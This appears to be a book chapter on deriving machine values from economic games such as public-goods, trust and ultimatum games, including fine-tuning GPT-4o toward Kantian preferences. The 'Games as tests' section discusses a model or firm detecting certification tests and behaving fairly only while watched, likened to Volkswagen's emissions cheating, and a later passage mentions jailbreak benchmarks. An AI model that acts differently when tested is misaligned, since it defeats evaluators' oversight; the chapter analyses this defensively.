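Binmore thinks that people play the first round out of habit, and that only later rounds show what they do once they understand the game. A machine that copied first-round play would keep following a rule even when the enforcement that made it sensible was gone. That seems right, but later rounds are no better a guide to values. Members of a group that has stopped contributing have learned how to avoid losing money to one another, and they may still think that everyone should have contributed.

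### Paying to punish contributors

Experimenters can put enforcement back into the game by letting players punish one another. In American and Western European experiments with fixed groups, this always raised contributions. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested this with 1,120 students in 16 participant groups around the world, most in different countries.

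The students played the public-goods game in groups of four for ten rounds, with the same partners throughout. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned the usual 0.4 tokens to every player in the group. In one version, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay one token to deduct three from any of them. The table gives average contributions for five of the cities.

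| Students in | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When students could punish each other, those in Boston contributed 90% of their tokens and those in Athens 29%, the highest and lowest shares of the 16 groups. Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. A designer looking for the more cooperative of the two would therefore choose Boston or Muscat depending on which version of the game she used.

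The cities differed mainly in whom the students punished. In nearly every city, students paid to punish those who had contributed less than they had. In some cities they also paid to punish people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Boston had the least of it and Muscat the most, and in some cities students punished contributors as harshly as free-riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish did not significantly raise contributions.

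Antisocial punishment probably reduced cooperation somewhat, since someone who may be fined for contributing has less reason to contribute. But students in the cities with the most antisocial punishment were already contributing less in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Something else about those groups may have both lowered contributions and encouraged the punishment.

Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a free-rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Across all cities combined, players who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as a desire to be ahead of others, resentment of do-gooders, and a desire for everyone to behave alike. Some players may even have meant well, and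 punished people who had contributed the same amount as they had to get them to contribute more.

All of these players gave up money, and in the last round they could expect nothing in return. Wang and colleagues count any departure from self-interest as a human value, so their method would add some K to the payoff for fining a generous person. A machine built this way from the Muscat data would spend its owner's money on punishing people who contribute generously to the common pot.

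The Fehr–Schmidt formula treats the two kinds of punishment differently, as applying it to just the punisher and her target shows. She loses one token and he loses three. If he has more than she does, this narrows the gap by two tokens, and her utility rises if α is above 1/2. If he has the same or less, it widens the gap by two, and her utility rises only if β is below −1/2, meaning that she enjoys being ahead. A statistician who keeps to Fehr and Schmidt's limits, which exclude such a β, would have to treat antisocial punishment as noise, and the machine would not copy it. That may be the better outcome, but it would come from the limits rather than the students' behaviour.

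Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are more willing to say that tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging can be justified. The economist Herbert Gintis linked it to a lack of democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China is an exception, since it scores poorly on civil liberties and press freedom but its students did little antisocial punishment. With 16 groups and so many differences between countries, it's easy to find a characteristic that fits the results for most of the groups.

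### Whom the players trusted

In the experiments described so far, players knew nothing about one another except what they did. When players also know who their partner is, many treat some people worse than others.

In *Discrimination in a Segmented Society*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had Jewish Israelis play a trust game. First players sent significantly less to men of Eastern origin, whose families came from Asia and Africa, than to men of Ashkenazic origin, whose families came mostly from Europe. Players of Eastern origin also sent less to Eastern men, so the difference was not simply due to each group favouring its own.

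A first player might send less because he dislikes the other group, or because he expects to get less back. Fershtman and Gneezy used a dictator game, where only dislike could matter, to find out which. They concluded that the cause was a mistaken ethnic stereotype rather than dislike. In the ultimatum game the discrimination went the other way, because of a different stereotype. Proposers presumably thought Eastern men were more likely to refuse a low offer. Fershtman and Gneezy describe the whole pattern as confined to men.

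A machine could pick up the same prejudice as a preference or as a prediction. If the designer puts it into the objective, the machine will keep sending less to Eastern men no matter how they behave. If she puts it into the machine's predictions, the machine can learn from experience that the stereotype is wrong, but only if it sometimes sends them something and observes what they return.

Wang and colleagues' method is particularly unfair here, because it calculates the value of trustworthiness as just $15 times the share of first movers who trusted. Suppose that first movers trust 47% of partners from one group and 27% from another, and that both groups share equally often when trusted. The method would value trustworthiness at about $7 for the first group and $4 for the second, so the second group would appear less trustworthy only because first movers were prejudiced against it.

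Researchers can separate these causes if they use enough games. Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat (2026), in *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?*, had a large random sample of Jewish Israelis play four games with partners identifiable as women, Arabs, ultra-Orthodox Jews or Mizrahi Jews (Jews of Eastern origin). A dictator game measured negative feelings and inclinations towards fairness, a trust game measured mistrust, and a third game measured beliefs about competence. A designer with data from only one of these games could not tell which cause she was copying.

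Many more experiments have tested whether people favour their own group. A meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation found that they do, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect. If contributions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen contribution to someone's own group would exceed a randomly chosen contribution to outsiders about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) found that people in the nations studied generally cooperate more with their compatriots than with foreigners.

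Favouring one's own group and mistreating outsiders can produce the same gap in how players treat the two groups, but they pose different problems for a designer. Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven (2005), in *Discrimination and Nepotism*, told them apart by adding partners whose group the player did not know. Treating outsiders worse than these anonymous partners is discrimination, and treating one's own group better than them is favouritism. Fershtman and colleagues found evidence of discrimination among Flemish and Walloon players in Belgium. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, concluded by contrast that people are more motivated to help their own group than to harm the other.

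One remedy is to train the machine only on games between anonymous players, who don't know each other's group. This works well where people discriminate against outsiders, because the machine then treats everyone as people treat their own group. Where people favour insiders, it treats everyone as people treat outsiders, which is impartial but may be less generous than the designer expected. Romano and colleagues also found that concern for reputation increases cooperation with both groups, so she might do better to collect her data from games in which others can see what players do. She would then have to decide whether she wants a machine to behave as people do when someone is watching.

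### How a sample becomes a bias

The players are usually students, which matters for some purposes. In the dictator game, according to Henrich and colleagues, students usually give 20 to 30% on average, and their most common gift is nothing. Other adults in industrial societies give 40 to 50%, and their most common gift is half. The difference is large, though it rests on only a couple of studies. A designer who applied the Fehr–Schmidt formula to students' choices would tend to build a machine that keeps everything, while using other adults from the same area would tend to produce one that shares equally.

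In the ultimatum game, students and other adults play similarly, perhaps because the fear of refusal keeps everyone's offers close to half. So a designer can't correct for a student sample by adding the same amount to every estimate. Students may also be an unusual group to measure because of their age. People start out fairly selfish in these games as children and become more fair-minded until about 22, so the typical volunteer's preferences have only just settled or are still changing.

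Sampling from a few countries has a similar effect. While researchers had tested punishment only in the United States and Western Europe, they could reasonably believe that it always raises contributions. A designer who trusted those results might have given a machine the power to fine free-riders and installed it in places where fines lead to revenge. Even Herrmann and colleagues used only undergraduates, which was sensible for their purpose because it kept differences in age and class from being mistaken for differences between societies. But their results for "Athens" and "Muscat" therefore describe only some students in those cities, and nobody knows whether the students' parents would have played the same way.

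Favouritism can get worse when a designer pools the data. Suppose that 80% of players belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that everyone contributes 10 tokens when the partner is from their own group and 8 when the partner is from the other. All the players are equally partial. A machine that copies the average contribution to each kind of partner will give

- to a partner from A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 tokens
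- to a partner from B: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4 tokens

The machine belongs to neither group, but it favours the majority. Making the sample more representative would not help if the population is 80% A. Weighting the two groups equally would give every partner 9 tokens, but each member of B would then have four times as much influence on the machine as each member of A. The designer also has to know which groups matter. In *Discrimination and In-Group Favoritism in a Citywide Trust Experiment* (2007), about 1,000 inhabitants of Zurich played a trust game in which they could vary their investment according to the district where their partner lived. Few designers would think of balancing their data by district.

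Pooling across countries raises the same problem of weights. The average contribution with punishment in Herrmann and colleagues' 16 groups was 12.9 tokens if each group counts once. But this counts Switzerland twice, for Zurich and St. Gallen, and China only once. The seven groups in Switzerland, Germany, Denmark, Britain, the United States and Australia averaged 16.0 tokens, and the other nine averaged 10.4, so including more Western European groups with similar results would have raised the overall average.

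### One society, an average, or local play

Faced with these differences, a designer can copy one society, average over many, or have the machine adapt to the people it deals with.

One advantage of copying a single society is that its offers, refusals and punishments fit together. The Machiguenga make low offers and accept them, so their bargaining rarely fails. Boston students punish free-riders and mostly accept the punishment, so their groups contribute nearly everything. A machine that combined one society's offers with another's refusals might be unable to make a deal even with a copy of itself. Copying one society is also honest, because anyone can find out whose standards the machine follows. Researchers have already trained separate agents on the play of two ethnic groups in the United States.

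But the machine will also interact with people from elsewhere, and what works with Boston students may not work with them. It is also not obvious how to justify choosing Boston. If the designer picks it because its students cooperate well, she is judging societies by her own standard, and could have given that standard to the machine directly. If she picks it because the data were available, the machine's values depend on where universities had money for experiments.

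Averaging avoids singling anyone out, so people from 16 countries who had to agree on one machine might accept an average when they would never accept one another's numbers. Extreme results, such as Muscat's antisocial punishment, would also count for less. However, a machine that follows the average may not fit any of the societies, just as one with the average β can behave like nobody in the population. Suppose it contributes the overall average of 12.9 tokens in a group of Boston students who contribute about 18. Players in Boston spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed up to ten tokens less than they had. Three such players would cost the machine about 8.6 tokens a round, although it saved only about 3 by contributing less. In Athens, where students contributed 5.7 tokens on average, the same machine would stand out for contributing more and might be punished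 for it.

Averaging offers from different societies also assumes that the offers measure the same thing. The Aché share freely, while the Hadza share for fear of gossip. An average of their offers describes neither motive, so it doesn't show what the machine should do when nobody can gossip about it.

A machine that adapts to local play, as a polite visitor does, would contribute 18 tokens in Boston and avoid overwhelming the Au with gifts. The best argument for this is that people can only cooperate with someone whose behaviour they understand, and the meaning of an offer depends on local custom. But a machine that adapts to everything would also learn to punish contributors in Muscat and mistrust Eastern men in Israel, so its designer would have to decide which local practices it should copy.

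It is also unclear how local the machine's standard should be. Tsimane villages differ from one another, and so do Hadza camps, although people often move between camps. The Global Preference Survey, which the economist Armin Falk and others published in 2018, measured altruism, trust and willingness to repay good and bad treatment among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Countries differed considerably, but people within the same country differed even more. A machine set to the national average would therefore fit many people poorly. One that adapted to each person would avoid this problem, but it would no longer follow a society's standard.

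A more promising version keeps the objective fixed and lets only the machine's predictions vary from place to place. It might always aim for a deal that both sides regard as decent, and learn that an offer of 60% won't achieve this among the Au. Mistaken stereotypes would then be errors that evidence can correct. But if the fixed objective is to earn as much as possible, local knowledge makes the machine's behaviour worse. Tsimane responders accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30% or less. A profit-seeking machine would learn to offer them almost nothing, while making better offers to people known to refuse. To prevent this, the designer has to set a minimum offer herself, and she can't derive it from the local refusal rate.

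## Writing a utility function from the games into a machine

The formulas all begin with the player's own payoff. People in an experiment can spend theirs, but software has no use for money. A designer therefore has to decide what "own payoff" means for a machine before she can use her α and β, whether she took them from Boston students or made them up.

### Whose payoff goes into the formula

The payoff in the formula could mean the machine's own reward. A system trained by reinforcement learning already has a score, which the formula could compare with other systems' scores. This is straightforward in a simulation, where the designer scores every agent in the same units. Outside a simulation, a firm might give its machine 1 point per sale while a competitor gives its own machine 100. After one sale each, the firm's machine would be 99 points behind under the formula, and it would catch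 up if the competitor's programmers divided all their scores by 100.

More often the machine acts for someone, and the natural payoff to use is that person's. Suppose an agent with an α of 1 is bargaining for its user over $100, and the other side offers $30. Accepting would leave the user $40 behind and is worth 30 − 1 × 40 = −10, so the agent refuses and the user gets nothing. If the user's own α is 1, he would have refused too. If it is 0.2, the offer was worth 30 − 0.2 × 40 = 22 to him, and the agent costs him $30 by acting on an aversion to inequality stronger than his own.

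Guilt causes more trouble than envy here. An agent with a guilt parameter (β) of 0.6, free to divide $100 between its user and a stranger, would give the stranger $50. An accountant who is that generous with a client's money is likely to lose her licence, even though people may be generous with their own.

The designer could instead have the machine add up both players' utilities. Suppose both have an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. The $70–$30 split is then worth 70 − 0.6 × 40 = 46 to the proposer and −10 to the responder. The total is 36, which is more than the zero that a refusal produces, so the machine accepts. If it counted only its user, the responder, it would refuse the same offer. A mediator should probably count both sides, but few people would pay for a bargaining agent that did. The designer also has to decide whose utilities to include. If two shops both do well by keeping their prices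 high, a formula that includes only the shops gives no weight to their customers.

The experiments can't show which of the three readings is right, because the person who decides is nearly always the person who gets paid. Researchers who have built machines from such formulas have collectively used all three.

### Inequity-averse agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built inequity aversion into the machine's own reward. They used reinforcement learning to train groups of agents in two simple video games. In one, agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns no reward. In the other, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them unpicked. Both games are social dilemmas that play out over time, and agents that pursued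 only their own apples did badly in them.

Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward. With N agents in the group, agent i received

r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here r_i is agent i's reward from the game at that moment, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The e terms are running totals of recent rewards, with older rewards gradually counting for less. Comparing rewards at a single moment would make little sense, because two agents seldom eat an apple at the same instant, so each would alternately be ahead and behind.

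The change helped in both games. Guilt was especially useful in the river game, where it made agents more willing to clean the river. Envy helped mainly through punishment. Agents could give up some of their own reward to fine others, and envious agents fined those that took too many apples.

The form of this reward comes from Fehr and Schmidt, but the weights do not come from human data. Hughes and colleagues gave some agents guilt without envy, although Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody's guilt exceeds his envy. A human estimate of β, the weight on guilt, would have been difficult to copy anyway. In the laboratory, β sets a penalty on the final division of the money, while these agents received a penalty at every step of a long game, so a β of 0.24 would not mean the same thing in both. The researchers wanted to know whether such motives could help a group of learning agents to cooperate,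 and the weights did not have to match human ones for that.

### Moral rewards for language models

Developers usually train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) objected that the values in such data are implicit and opaque. They proposed writing the value directly into a reward function, and used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

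One of their rewards was deontological, meaning that it penalised the model for breaking a rule, in this case the rule against defecting on a player who had just cooperated. Another was utilitarian and added up both players' payoffs.

These rewards can lead to different behaviour. Suppose again that two cooperators earn $3 each, two defectors earn $1 each, and a lone defector earns $5 while the other player gets nothing. The utilitarian reward is then 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. A machine that faces a constant defector scores 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it keeps cooperating and is exploited for as long as the game lasts. The deontological reward does not penalise defecting against a defector, so a machine that is also rewarded for its own payoff can protect itself by defecting.

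Tennant and colleagues found that this training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to several other games, but those games closely resembled the prisoner's dilemma used in training, with two players each choosing between two moves.

### How GPT-4o plays before training

Lu and colleagues followed the economists' formulas more closely and tested the result more widely. They first had GPT-4o play the 18 games that Van Leeuwen and Alger had used at Tilburg, 50 times each and in both roles. They told GPT-4o in the instructions that each point was worth 50 cents, but did not pay it.

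GPT-4o cooperated far more often than people do. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemmas it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and in the trust games it reciprocated trust 95% of the time, compared with 33%. Its choices also varied little with the payoffs. People's cooperation as first movers ranged from 18% to 43%, depending on how much they could gain from it, while GPT-4o's never fell below 94%. Raising the stated value of a point to $5,000 made little difference.

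Fitting the combined formula to GPT-4o's choices gave 0.04 for envy (α), 0.61 for guilt (β) and 0.05 for Kantian weight (κ). The human estimates were 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10. Lu and colleagues regard the GPT-4o numbers as a summary of its behaviour, not a measurement of preferences inside it. They suspect it was following a fixed rule to cooperate whenever possible.

Three of the researchers later reported different figures for the same study. Chen, Hansen and Lu (2026), in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, give GPT-4o's guilt as 0.67, its envy as 0.18 and its Kantian weight as statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another draft of the study, *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, matches the original figures, in which the Kantian weight is small but significantly above zero. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. In both versions GPT-4o has more than twice as much guilt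 as people, but its envy is either about the same as theirs or a quarter of it, so any single figure for envy should be quoted with care.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more. In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues adapted the human instructions for a machine, and GPT-4o cooperated 2% of the time with a player who had just defected. With the instructions that the people at Tilburg had read, it did so 95% of the time. In one game, cooperating meant taking 10 points and leaving the defector with 90, when GPT-4o could have had 15 points for each of them, and it chose this in all 50 sessions. No positive amount of envy or guilt would produce this choice, since it leaves GPT-4o with fewer points and behind the defector. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar, which is fair for the other games but not for this one.

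Other models may play differently. Chen and colleagues call off-the-shelf assistants "nice but naïve" and write that other frontier models in the study show similar patterns. But o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, hardly ever cooperated. They accepted every offer in the ultimatum games and expected little cooperation from others. Both are newer than GPT-4o, so a designer cannot assume that GPT-4o's excess of guilt will carry over to the next model she uses.

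### Installing self-interest and Kantian morality

Telling GPT-4o to be selfish had little effect. When the prompt asked it to earn as many points as possible for itself, it still repaid nearly every act of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas. Lu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on worked examples instead.

They trained two versions, each on 400 prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. The payoffs varied, and each example contained the best choice under that version's formula and the reasoning behind it. The self-interested version set α, β and κ to zero. The *homo moralis* version also set α (envy) and β (guilt) to zero, but set κ to 0.5, which gives self-interest and the Kantian concern equal weight.

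In one example, two cooperators get 81 points each, two defectors get 38 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the other player gets 34. The training examples assume that 28% of second movers repay cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection. A self-interested first mover therefore compares

- cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2
- defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

and cooperates. As second mover, she defects, because 90 is more than 81.

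*Homo moralis* also cooperates when she moves first, but she repays cooperation when she moves second. If both players did the same, each would get 81 points. If both cooperated when moving first but betrayed cooperation when moving second, the first mover would get 34 and the second 90, an average of 62. The difference of 19 points matters more to her than the 1.5 points she loses on average by repaying cooperation, given that only 33% of first movers cooperate.

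The percentages in this calculation are beliefs that people reported at Tilburg, and they are the only human data in the training examples. They concern what others will do, not what the machine's objective should be. The designers chose κ, setting it at five times the human estimate. Their choice doesn't affect this example, because any κ above about 0.07 leads to the same play. But if the four payoffs are 90, 65, 25 and 10, an agent with a κ of 0.5 cooperates first and repays cooperation, while one with the human κ of 0.10 defects in both roles.

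After training, Lu and colleagues had both versions play all 18 games and fitted the formula again.

| | α (envy) | β (guilt) | κ (Kantian weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested version, result | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| *Homo moralis* version, target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
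| *Homo moralis* version, result | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Most of the estimates moved in the intended direction. The Kantian weight, κ, of the *homo moralis* version came close to its target, although much of GPT-4o's original guilt remained. The self-interested version's Kantian weight rose when it should have fallen. By these estimates, that version has about as much guilt as the average person at Tilburg and more Kantian morality. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to play as it does, or that 400 examples may have been too few.

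The individual choices show where the training failed. The self-interested version cooperated first in every prisoner's dilemma, even when its stated expectations implied that defecting would earn more. In one game, those expectations implied about 27 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the training set, which contained many games in which cooperating first was the best choice. The same version repaid trust 55% of the time in the trust games, though self-interest requires keeping everything. In a variant without identity cues (statements about who the agent is), the figure was 9%.

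The results were worse in the ultimatum games, where training on a different game moved both versions further from their own formulas. A responder could accept 15 points out of 100 or refuse and get 10, so accepting scores higher under both formulas. GPT-4o accepted 54% of these offers before training. Afterwards, the self-interested version accepted none of them and the *homo moralis* version accepted 2%. Both versions also refused most offers of 20, nearly all of which GPT-4o had accepted before training.

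Chen and colleagues write that this approach is valuable because it makes the choice of values legible, not because Kantian reasoning is the one true morality. People can read "κ = 0.5" and argue about it, which they can't easily do with thousands of ratings of chatbot answers. This is an advantage, but the number people can read is the target, and the machine's behaviour can differ from it. A citizen who read the specification of the *homo moralis* version would learn that it has no guilt or envy, and would be surprised to see it turn down 15 points to get 10.

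### Jailbreaks and cars

The most striking results came from tests unrelated to games. On a benchmark of 100 harmful requests combined with known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules), Lu and colleagues report that the safety score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 after fine-tuning. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.88. The fine-tuned model also did well on questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, and it refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Its score for avoiding hallucination (false statements presented as fact) stayed at 0.38.

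Chen and colleagues credit these gains to Kantian fine-tuning. Comparing the Kantian and self-interested versions would test that claim. If the self-interested version resisted jailbreaks equally well, the gains would have come from the fine-tuning itself and not from the values. But Lu and colleagues discuss a single "fine-tuned model" in this part of the study, without saying which version it was or comparing the two. They had already trained both, so the comparison would have taken little extra work.

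There are other plausible explanations. All 800 training examples consist of careful reasoning that ends in an answer, and a model that has learned to reason through requests may be harder to trick, whatever objective it has learned. A model that responded to jailbreaks with irrelevant calculations would also score as safe, but the improvement on harmless requests counts against this explanation, since such a model would have done worse on them. The Kantian examples may also have taught GPT-4o something broader about being good. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model on insecure code made its behaviour worse in many unrelated areas, so narrow training can have wide effects. Nobody can attribute the 0.84 to κ until someone has run the comparison.

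Lu and colleagues compared the *homo moralis* and self-interested versions on dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one survey, the respondent imagines riding in a car that must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. Both versions answered that the car should save the pedestrians. They also rated, from 0 to 100, their willingness to buy a car that always saves the larger number. The *homo moralis* version answered about 66 whether the fellow passenger was a relative or a colleague. The self-interested version answered 20 for a relative and 88 for a colleague.

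The respondent is in the car in both cases, so self-interest does not easily explain the drop from 88 to 20, although they interpret it as self-interest responding to higher stakes. A self-interested buyer should want the car that protects its passengers. This version gave that car a score of 0 with a relative on board and 1 with a colleague. Its answers favoured the car that would kill the respondent, with some allowance for family. Four hundred games played for points had apparently not trained it to count its own survival as a payoff, perhaps because it has nothing to lose in a crash.

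### Two shops and a Kantian

The pricing experiment is closer to something firms might actually use. Two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit costs $1 to make, and firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units at prices p₁ and p₂. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge about $1.47. If one owner ran both firms, she would charge about $1.93 and earn half as much again. Economists and regulators worry that pricing software will drift towards the higher price without anyone having agreed to it.

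Lu and colleagues used two prompts. One stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged the agents to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices in dollars over the last 20 rounds, from three runs of each pairing.

| Pair of agents | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested version | 1.726 | 1.475 |
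| *Homo moralis* version | 1.639 | 1.436 |

The *homo moralis* agents charged the least under both prompts, and their prices changed the least from one prompt to the other. When Lu and colleagues paired one with a self-interested agent, the two charged nearly the same price, about $1.67 under the first prompt and $1.49 under the second. In their table, the self-interested version's price is only a little more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and they report that GPT-4o's prices did not exceed the monopoly level. Chen and colleagues describe higher prices, with untrained GPT-4o sometimes exceeding the monopoly price and the self-interested version settling at it.

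Lu and colleagues describe the low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the formula implies high prices. A firm that, like *homo moralis*, considers how much it would earn if its rival charged the same price is solving the same problem as a cartel, and the most profitable price is $1.93.

The formula also gives an exact price for any κ. When two identical *homo moralis* firms play a single round, neither has a reason to change its price p if

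p − 1 = 1 / (4 · (1 − (1 + κ) · s))

where s is each firm's sales divided by 100. With κ at 0 the solution is $1.47, and with κ at 1 it is $1.93. With κ at 0.5, the weight that the designers installed, it is about $1.71. Under the undercutting prompt, the *homo moralis* agents charged $1.44, which is below the price that pure self-interest would produce.

So the low prices probably didn't come from the Kantian weight. The training examples described the model as having a moral concern for "the right thing to do", and GPT-4o had already been trained on a great deal of writing about morality. It may have picked up the ordinary idea that decent sellers don't overcharge. Customers would benefit from the low prices, but a regulator who approved the agent because of its formula would be relying on a formula that favours high prices. It favours them because it counts only the two firms' payoffs,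 so a firm that universalises its own behaviour considers only what would be good for firms. For the formula itself to produce low prices, the designer would have to include the customers' payoffs.

### Games as tests

A designer can avoid some of these problems by using games only to test a finished machine, as Wang and colleagues proposed to do with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because it then doesn't matter how the machine came to behave as it does.

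Chen and colleagues want to use such tests as the basis for certifying AI systems. An accredited evaluator would choose games that match the system's job, then have the system play them with varied payoffs, roles and wording. Agents that set prices would play pricing games, and the evaluator would compare their prices with competitive ones. Agents that manage other people's money would play trust games, which would test whether they still return the money as the payoff for keeping it grows. Agents that allocate public benefits would have to treat people the same regardless of who they are.

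The evaluator would need access to the system but not to its code or training data. Chen and colleagues compare this to regulators' stress tests, in which banks have to show that they would survive a crisis but don't have to disclose everything their managers think. A certificate would cover one version of the model, with specific instructions and tools, in a specific field, and the developer would have to repeat the tests if any of these changed.

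The scheme would give firms a reason to take part. In the lighter version, a developer that passed the tests, disclosed information about the model's training rewards and documented its trials would be presumed not to have been negligent if the system later caused harm, though a claimant could still try to prove otherwise. In the stricter version, developers of high-impact systems would have to buy insurance, and insurers would presumably demand certificates before selling it.

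The experiments with GPT-4o suggest that such tests could be useful. An evaluator who tried both sets of instructions would have found that GPT-4o's response to a defector depended almost entirely on the wording, and could have refused the certificate without a theory of the right response. The experiments also support the rule that a certificate should be narrow. The *homo moralis* version would have passed most tests based on the prisoner's dilemma, and an evaluator who ran only those tests would not have learned that it turns down good offers in the ultimatum game.

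One objection is that a model may recognise a famous game. Language models have read thousands of descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, and a firm could add a layer of software that detects the standard games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues raise this objection and offer two safeguards. The evaluator can draw each test from an enormous number of combinations of payoffs, descriptions and settings, so the firm can't prepare for them one by one. The evaluator could also detect a layer that plays fair whatever the payoffs, because its choices would not change when the payoffs did. Chen and colleagues would treat any such device the way emissions law treats software that makes a car run cleanly only during inspections.

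These safeguards should work against a crude layer, but they are weaker against a capable model that can detect when it is being tested. Even in a game it has not seen before, such a model can infer from the payoffs what a fair and sensible player would do, vary its choices accordingly, and then behave differently once it is at work. Volkswagen's cheating came to light after researchers measured its cars' exhaust on the road. A similar check would be a better safeguard here, comparing the prices a certified agent charges real customers with those it charged in the test.

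## Learning a reward from how people play

Lu and colleagues chose κ themselves and wrote training examples to match it. A designer who would rather not choose the weights can have an algorithm infer them from human play. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most of a reward the designer supplies, while inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Economists do much the same when they fit α and β to choices in the ultimatum game, but inverse reinforcement learning can also handle long sequences of actions, such as driving across a city or playing many rounds of a game. Hausladen and colleagues applied it to repeated public-goods games.

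### From actions to a reward

Take a cooking game in which a player can put each onion in her own pot or pass it to another cook.

1. The researcher records what she does. Suppose she cooks 84 onions and passes 16.
2. The researcher chooses the features, meaning the aspects of a situation that the reward can depend on. Here they are whether an onion is in her own pot and whether the other cook has one.
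3. The researcher assumes something about how people pursue rewards. The usual assumption is the logit rule, in which λ sets how often she makes random mistakes.
4. A computer finds the weights that make her actions most likely. If an onion in her own pot counts as 1 and λ is 0.5, the other cook's onion must be worth about 0.17 to her.
5. The designer trains a machine to earn as much of this reward as possible. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, including situations the player never faced.

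The answer depends heavily on the assumption about mistakes. When a player passes 16% of her onions, the weight on the other cook's onion is 1 − 1.66λ. If λ is 0.2, the weight is 0.67, so she cares a good deal about the other cook. If λ is 1, the weight is −0.66, so she would prefer the other cook to have nothing and passes onions only by mistake. Watching her in kitchens where passing takes more or less time would help distinguish these cases, if λ is the same in every kitchen.

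The last step can also go wrong even if the weights are right. A machine that values its own onion at 1 and the other cook's at 0.17 will never pass one, although the player passed 16. To behave as she did, the machine would also have to copy her mistakes.

In a longer game, the computer finds the weights by trial and error. It tries a reward, trains an agent on it, and compares how often the agent and the people reach each situation. If the people give away onions more often than the agent does, the computer raises the reward for giving and repeats these steps.

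The reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers may describe a player's strategy rather than her goal. In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020) had two expert players touch targets that appeared on a screen for one second each. Every target was worth one point, but if an expert always went for nearby targets first, the method would assign those targets a higher reward. The researchers used the learned rewards to set the points for new players, and some of these groups touched more targets than a control group. A learned reward can therefore be useful for coaching whether or not it captures what the expert wanted. Rucker and colleagues prefer to treat such rewards "simply as information about behavior".

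### Passing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to train separate agents on the play of two groups in the United States, 190 people who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They argue that cultures differ too much for one moral code to suit every machine, and that a machine should instead learn the values of the community around it, as a child does.

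Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks worked in separate halves of a kitchen and had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as they could. Each soup took three onions and earned its cook 10 points. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time she could have spent on her own soups. The other cook was a bot, though participants didn't know this. It displayed an exclamation mark to ask for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

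In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. Oliveira and colleagues divided this play into 2,958 short traces. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her pot or on the bridge, and 476 of them (16%) ended at the bridge. They trained one agent on each group's traces. For comparison, they trained two more agents, one only on traces that ended in sharing and one only on traces that ended in cooking.

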